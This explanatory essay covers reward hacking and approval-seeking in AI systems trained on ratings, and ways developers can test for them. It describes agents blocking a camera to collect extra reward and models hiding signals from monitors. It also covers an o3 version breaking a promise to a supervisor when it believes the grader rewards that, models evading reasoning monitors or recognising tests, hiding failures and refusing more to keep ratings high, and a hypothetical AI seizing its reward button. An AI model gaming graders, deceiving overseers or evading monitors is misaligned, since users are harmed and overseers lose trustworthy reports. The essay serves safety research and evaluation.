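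*MONA three month later* reports that the hidden signals appeared even without pressure from the monitor, which penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers suspect that ordinary safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality. Removing a monitor would therefore not necessarily make the model state such reasoning openly.

In the last test, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and collected the reward for two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.

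### What MONA costs

A system trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained to maximize it. This can be an improvement when the measure is wrong, as in the programming test, but it is a loss when the measure is right. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move looked like a mistake, but it proved to be brilliant. An overseer who agreed with them would have marked it down, and a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

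Good approval is also hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the result on the grid, where the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and 0% under MONA with ideal approval. When a trained model supplied the approval instead, the best version still did not cheat, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. These were small pilot runs, and the agent seems to have learned too little rather than found a new way to cheat.

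In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe. They advised better monitoring first. The Hugging Face attack gives some reason to doubt that advice for agents with wide access to computers, though the attack was not a catastrophe.

### Foresight or hindsight

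MONA's protection requires that approval not depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and rewarding the rewritten application according to how that decision turned out. The hidden signals came back because the model being trained learned which tone would influence the copy, even though the copy itself was not learning.

This conflicts with the advice to collect hindsight ratings. Liang and colleagues found that chatbots served customers better when raters saw a simulated outcome before rating. Farquhar and colleagues respond that flattering or misleading someone takes only one step. They argue that developers should deal with it in other ways, because showing raters the outcome gives the system a reason to manipulate that outcome.

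Which danger is greater depends on what the system can influence. A shopping chatbot cannot change the television that arrives, so hindsight ratings suit it well. A coding agent can write the tests, logs and progress report that its user will later rely on, so an informed judgement of each step is safer, provided the steps are small enough for somebody to understand.

MONA needs an overseer who makes an informed judgement about where a step is leading. A user who presses thumbs-up because a reply was pleasant has not made that judgement.

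### When the rater is persuaded

MONA removes the incentive to set up future rewards, but not the incentive to influence the approval of the current step. Farquhar and colleagues say that the system may still gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. Letting the system explain its reasons gives the overseer more information, but also gives the system a better chance to mislead them. Flattery and false reports need only one step, so MONA does not prevent them.

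The rater is the one target that a developer cannot isolate from a chatbot, because the chatbot has to talk to its users. The developer can instead base the reward on something the conversation cannot change. *Agent Incentives* (2021) applies this idea to a system that recommends articles and earns reward for clicks. The system may gain by shifting people's opinions towards whatever makes them click more. Changing their opinions no longer helps if the reward is based on a prediction of what they would have clicked on with their original opinions. For the email assistant, the developer could predict how users would have rated a curt message before the assistant began praising curt messages.

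Everitt and colleagues describe a more general version that uses the feedback the user would have given if the system had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Both methods require a good prediction of something that did not happen.

The data used to train the prediction model can also bring the problem back. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers commonly train such models on users' past clicks. If earlier recommendations have changed how people respond, the model learns the changed responses, and the system may again adapt to its own influence. A developer who retrains the model every few hours on fresh ratings would therefore undo much of the protection. Ratings from people who have never used the assistant would be safer but would reveal less about what its users want.

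Removing a system's incentive to influence people does not stop it from influencing them either. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tested a related method on simulated readers whose tastes shifted towards whatever they saw most often. Their tastes still changed, though more slowly than under ordinary training. An accurate system kept showing readers the topics they already liked, which was enough to narrow their interests.

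## Testing whether a model is beneficial or only seeks approval

A developer who protects the rating channel and times the ratings well still has to judge the trained system. One email assistant might send whatever serves the user best, while another sends whatever it predicts the user will rate highly. If the user always recognises a good email, both assistants send the same emails and earn the same ratings, so the developer cannot tell from the ratings which one they have trained.

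Training cannot separate a beneficial model from one that only seeks approval either, because it acts only on differences in reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses the term reward-seeking for choosing actions because they seem likely to score well with whatever does the grading. The usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson is to add training examples where the right and wrong lessons lead to different actions. For example, one game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin exposes that mistake. But an agent that correctly predicts what its grader rewards will collect the coin wherever it is, so it never loses any reward.

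An assistant that serves the user and one that pursues ratings behave differently when the rater makes mistakes or when nobody is rating. Only the first has a reason to keep the salary spreadsheet private even when nobody would ever find out.

### Does training on ratings produce approval-seekers?

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that rating errors favour a model that seeks approval. Even a small error can matter when training repeats it. In an invented example, raters judge 98 of every 100 replies correctly, and in the other two a misleading reply earns one point more than an honest one. An assistant that aims for ratings then earns an average of 0.02 points more per reply. If each round of training raised the odds of that strategy by 2%, the odds would be about 50 times higher after 200 rounds.

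Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex with human feedback on many kinds of tasks. A supplement to the essay, Cold Takes' *Appendices*, considers several ways to fix the problem. In one, Magma has sixth-graders rate how honestly Alex answers third-graders, then has ninth-graders rate how it answers sixth-graders, and so on. Alex might learn to be honest in case somebody better informed is checking. But the chain has to end with Magma's best raters, and Alex can act as if those raters are always checking. If the medieval Church had trained Alex using its finest scholars, complete honesty would still not have earned the most reward.

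Magma could also require Alex to justify its answers. Cotra expects this to work in mathematics, where people can check a proof, but less well in economics or policy, where many people find bad arguments convincing. Using a wider range of raters might cancel out some of their biases, but nearly everyone responds to flattery. Magma could also stage fake opportunities to hack the rating website and penalise Alex for taking them. Cotra thinks this would probably prevent some real hacking, because Alex could not be sure which opportunities were traps. But Cotra thinks all these measures change which strategy earns the most reward without changing Alex's aim of earning it.

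This argument applies most clearly to a system that already plans around its reward. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 to the assumption that reinforcement learning produces such systems by definition. Reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. If an assistant writes a polite email without planning for a good rating, a thumbs-up makes it more polite but doesn't necessarily train it to seek ratings. Meta's chatbot, which learned to say goodbye in reply to a greeting, looks like an example of a habit strengthened this way, since a system that was working out how to please the user would probably have chosen a better reply.

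But if a system does think about its grader, and this helps it score well, training will strengthen that thinking too. Cotra wrote in 2022 that the models of the time lacked the awareness to do this, so experiments on them could reveal little. Some more recent models clearly do reason about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of a study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), describes how they asked a training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. Stray metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

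Still, o3 may have goals other than reward. In a comment on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one reader doubts that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, and thinks the evidence counts against models being pure reward optimisers. But the reader also suggests that reinforcement learning may make sufficiently capable systems at least partly pursue whatever training favours.

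Byrnes argues that some designs would want the rating itself. *Reward button alignment* (2025) considers a brain-like AI that plans using a model of the world and learns from experience which situations are good. Its reward comes from a physical button on a wall. Byrnes expects that after a few presses the AI would want more, much as an animal wants an addictive drug after a few doses. This requires several conditions:

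- The AI already understands the world fairly well.
- It can see somebody press the button just before each reward, so it learns to value the press.
- Any other sources of reward are much weaker.
- People have pressed the button when they promised to.

A developer could get useful work out of an AI that only wants a button pressed. In one of Byrnes's examples, the owner gives the AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if it turns the money into $1 billion and a year of checking finds no lawbreaking. But Byrnes calls the plan terrible, because a sufficiently capable AI would manipulate the owner or seize the button. A commenter objected that people with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug, so the AI might remove its own desire for the button. The reply was that people resist a drug because they have other desires, which the developer would have switched off in the AI.

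Byrnes also considers hiding the button. The AI sends an email, and the developer sometimes pauses the AI while people read and score the email. When the AI resumes, it receives the reward without seeing anyone give it, so it should come to like sending good emails rather than seeing button presses. Byrnes still expects such an AI to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power.

Today's chatbots are closer to the hidden-button version, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down normally changes the model later and does not appear in the conversation. They may also be too different for the argument to apply. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) describes the main concern as a learning algorithm "different from and more powerful than LLMs" (large language models).

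### Giving the grader and the user different wishes

Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by making models believe that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. They established each belief by training the models on about 4,600 invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. Stating the preferences in a prompt would not have been reliable, because the models might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences.

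They began with choices that do not matter much. A programmer using the language Python can build a list in a single line, called a list comprehension, or with a longer loop. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them.

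If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

The researchers needed to give the grader and users conflicting preferences because teaching the model about only one of them gave misleading results. A model that learns the grader likes comprehensions may reasonably conclude that users like them too, and start writing them to be helpful.

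Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law that served as a control. They retrained 36 copies of each version and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Preferences changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the models had not simply become more responsive to every authority. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some longer coding tasks.

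They then tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often the model broke this promise. Each rate is based on about 300 trials.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
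| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken the promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% figure doesn't mean that they taught it to lie. It broke the promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, which is striking because it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

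To check that the method measured what they intended, Højmark and colleagues tried it on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 86 points for one cheating model and 33 for its original. For the other pair it was 15 and 2. They also trained three models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, but the exception still matters for anyone using the method on an assistant trained to satisfy users.

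The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was an automatic program, so the results don't show that satisfaction ratings would have the same effect. The paper says a model may follow rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training. Training on the invented documents could also have changed more than the model's beliefs.

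In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on a different model, Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It may not have become a reward-seeker, but the failure is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results.

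A developer could adapt the method to satisfaction ratings by inventing documents in which raters prefer long emails and users prefer short ones, then reversing the preferences. This would show whether the assistant follows its raters or its users when it believes they disagree.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training on a wide variety of tasks prevents simple mistakes such as always running to the right, but it may also favour reward-seeking, a strategy that works across many tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours such general strategies.

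Training on many kinds of task can strengthen thinking about what the grader wants more than any task-specific trick, even if the model uses tricks far more often. As a simplified example, suppose a model gets 10,000 attempts at one kind of task. It uses a trick specific to that task in 10% of attempts and thinks about what the grader wants in 0.1%, and both always succeed. Training then strengthens the trick 1,000 times and thinking about the grader 10 times. If the same 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own trick, training strengthens each trick only once. It still strengthens thinking about the grader 10 times, because the same thinking works on every kind of task.

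In this example, the two are equal at 100 kinds of task. If the model initially thought about the grader a tenth as often, they would be equal at 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, describes a similar trade-off in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare, and presents this as a hypothesis about real training.

Users' requests vary widely, so the prediction could matter for satisfaction training. But trying to help the user also works across many tasks, as long as raters judge correctly, so variety should favour both helpfulness and reward-seeking over narrow tricks. Which of the two does better still depends on how often the ratings are wrong, as in Cotra's argument.

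### Comparing ratings with checked outcomes

A developer can learn a lot without determining why a model behaves as it does. If an assistant falsely confirms bookings, users miss their flights whether it does so out of habit or to get higher ratings. The most direct test is to compare users' opinions of the assistant's work with the actual results.

Suppose the developer randomly samples 400 booking conversations from before training on ratings and 400 from afterwards. It asks every user in the sample for a rating, not only those who would volunteer one, and checks the airline's records to see whether each booking exists. Before training, 78% of users are satisfied and 76% have a booking. Afterwards, 90% are satisfied and 74% have one. Each figure has a margin of error of up to about four points, so the small fall in bookings could be chance. The rise in satisfaction is too large to be chance,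 and it did not come from more people getting their flights.

If no record can settle the question, as with the apology to Dana, a developer can ask independent people who have heard both sides, or ask the user again later. These judgements can also be wrong, but they don't repeat the error of a user who rated the reply highly because it was pleasant to read.

### Changing what the rater can see

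The next test is to give the assistant the same problem twice, once where the user can see it and once where they cannot. For example, the developer can arrange for a booking to fail, show the error on the user's screen in half the trials and hide it in the other half. An honest assistant should report the failure equally often in both. The developer should run the test on versions from before and after training on ratings, since the assistant may already have been less honest about hidden errors. Here is an invented set of results:

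| | Reports the failure when the user can see it | Reports it when the user cannot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| After training on ratings | 97% | 62% | 35 points |

The gap between visible and hidden failures has grown by 29 points, but a developer who tested only visible failures would think honesty had improved slightly.

The assistant also has to know that the user can see the error, for instance from a message in the booking system. Otherwise the test can't measure whether its honesty depends on what the user sees. The developer should vary other details too, because the assistant might recognise a particular error message from training rather than work out who can see it. The low rate of honest reports is a fault worth fixing in either case, but the cause affects how far the fault is likely to spread to other tasks.

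### Sampling vulnerable users separately

An average can hide severe harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of an assistant's users are vulnerable to its bad advice, and 80% of their conversations go wrong. If a reviewer reads 100 conversations chosen at random, the expected number of bad ones is

100 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6,

or about two. If the reviewer instead reads 100 conversations from the vulnerable group, about 80 will be bad. Finding that many by reading at random would take about 5,000 conversations.

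The developer must then weight the results correctly. If 80 of 100 conversations with vulnerable users go wrong and 1 of 100 with everyone else, the overall rate is

0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.6%.

Pooling the two samples would give 40.5%, which greatly exaggerates how common the problem is. But the overall rate of 2.6% doesn't show how badly the assistant treats the vulnerable group, so the developer should report that group's rate as well.

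It is hard to know which users to sample, because people in a crisis may not say so and looking for them could invade their privacy. Simulated users avoid these problems and let the developer change one detail at a time, such as whether a user mentions having recently quit drinking. However, the developer will still miss any group it has not thought of. General safety tests can't replace testing on specific groups, since the models that Williams and colleagues trained scored better on general tests while still harming the users who rewarded the harmful behavior.

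### Counting refusals, questions and unreported failures

An assistant can also avoid bad ratings by attempting less, as Cursor's coding agent did. A developer should therefore record how every task ended, including those the assistant never attempted. Suppose two versions of an assistant each receive the same 1,000 tasks:

| How the task ended | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | 700 | 690 |
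| Stopped to ask a question | 80 | 170 |
| Refused | 40 | 60 |
| Failed and said so | 130 | 40 |
| Failed without saying so | 50 | 40 |

The new version completes slightly fewer tasks than the old one and hides half of its failures, up from 28%. It seems much more reliable because it fails on about 10% of the tasks it attempts, down from 20%, and users hear about only 40 failures instead of 130. Ratings would probably go up, because users see fewer failures and may find the questions thoughtful.

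An assistant that asks more questions or refuses more often than the old version is not necessarily worse. The old version may have guessed which spreadsheet to send when it should have asked. To find out, evaluators have to read a sample of the questions and check whether the assistant already had enough information to proceed.

### Varying the weight on ratings

These comparisons can show that a model has become worse without showing that ratings are the cause. To test that, a developer can train several versions that differ only in how much weight the ratings get, including one where they get none. Meta did this with hearts. The developer should then run the other tests on each version instead of comparing only their ratings.

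Suppose the assistant leaves 5% of its failures unreported when ratings have no weight, 6% at a weight of 0.1 and 15% at 0.3. The jump suggests that 0.1 is much safer than 0.3, though the developer should train a version at 0.2 to see where the rise begins. If the figure were 15% at all three weights, the ratings would probably not be the cause, and removing them would not help. Training runs with the same settings can turn out differently by chance, so the developer should repeat at least some of the runs.

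Training several large models is expensive. A developer can run the comparison on smaller models first, but smaller models may respond differently to ratings. Testing saved versions from a single training run is cheaper and shows when a problem begins, but it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of everything else the model learned during that time. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking throughout training, and suggest that a sudden increase might be an early warning that the grader is rewarding something the developer did not intend.

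### How the tests can fail

A good average score can hide a specific failure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

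OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions. A business that uses the model in a different product should measure the omissions again, because its own instructions may not have the same effect.

The other problem is that a model may recognise a test. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither the omissions nor the awareness of tests is evidence about the effects of satisfaction ratings, since many other parts of a model's training could have caused them.

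Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 70% of tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of

10% × (1 − 0.7) = 3%.

If a later version recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1%. The model would then appear three times safer to the developer, although it treats real users exactly as before.

More reinforcement learning can make models say more often that they are being tested. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* compares two versions of the open Olmo model that differ only in that the later one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version said it was being tested in roughly twice as many cases. Such statements were almost absent at first, became more common when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply during training on preferences between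 answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning.

A model can recognise a grader without saying so, so counting its remarks about being graded can miss this awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

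A model can game a test for reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that choice. The model appears to care about users, but its stated reason is the reward. Teaching a model beliefs through training documents makes such gaming less likely than stating them in a prompt, but the researchers are unsure whether the method will keep working as models become more aware of such interventions.

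One partial answer is to check real conversations after they have ended. If the developer chooses them at random and looks up the outcomes later, the model cannot tell from a conversation whether it will be checked. A model that suspects any conversation might be checked has a reason to behave well in all of them, much as Cotra expected of Alex when it could not tell real opportunities from traps. But these checks come too late for the users in the sample, so tests before release still have to cover irreversible actions. Test results also help only if the developer acts on them, and OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.
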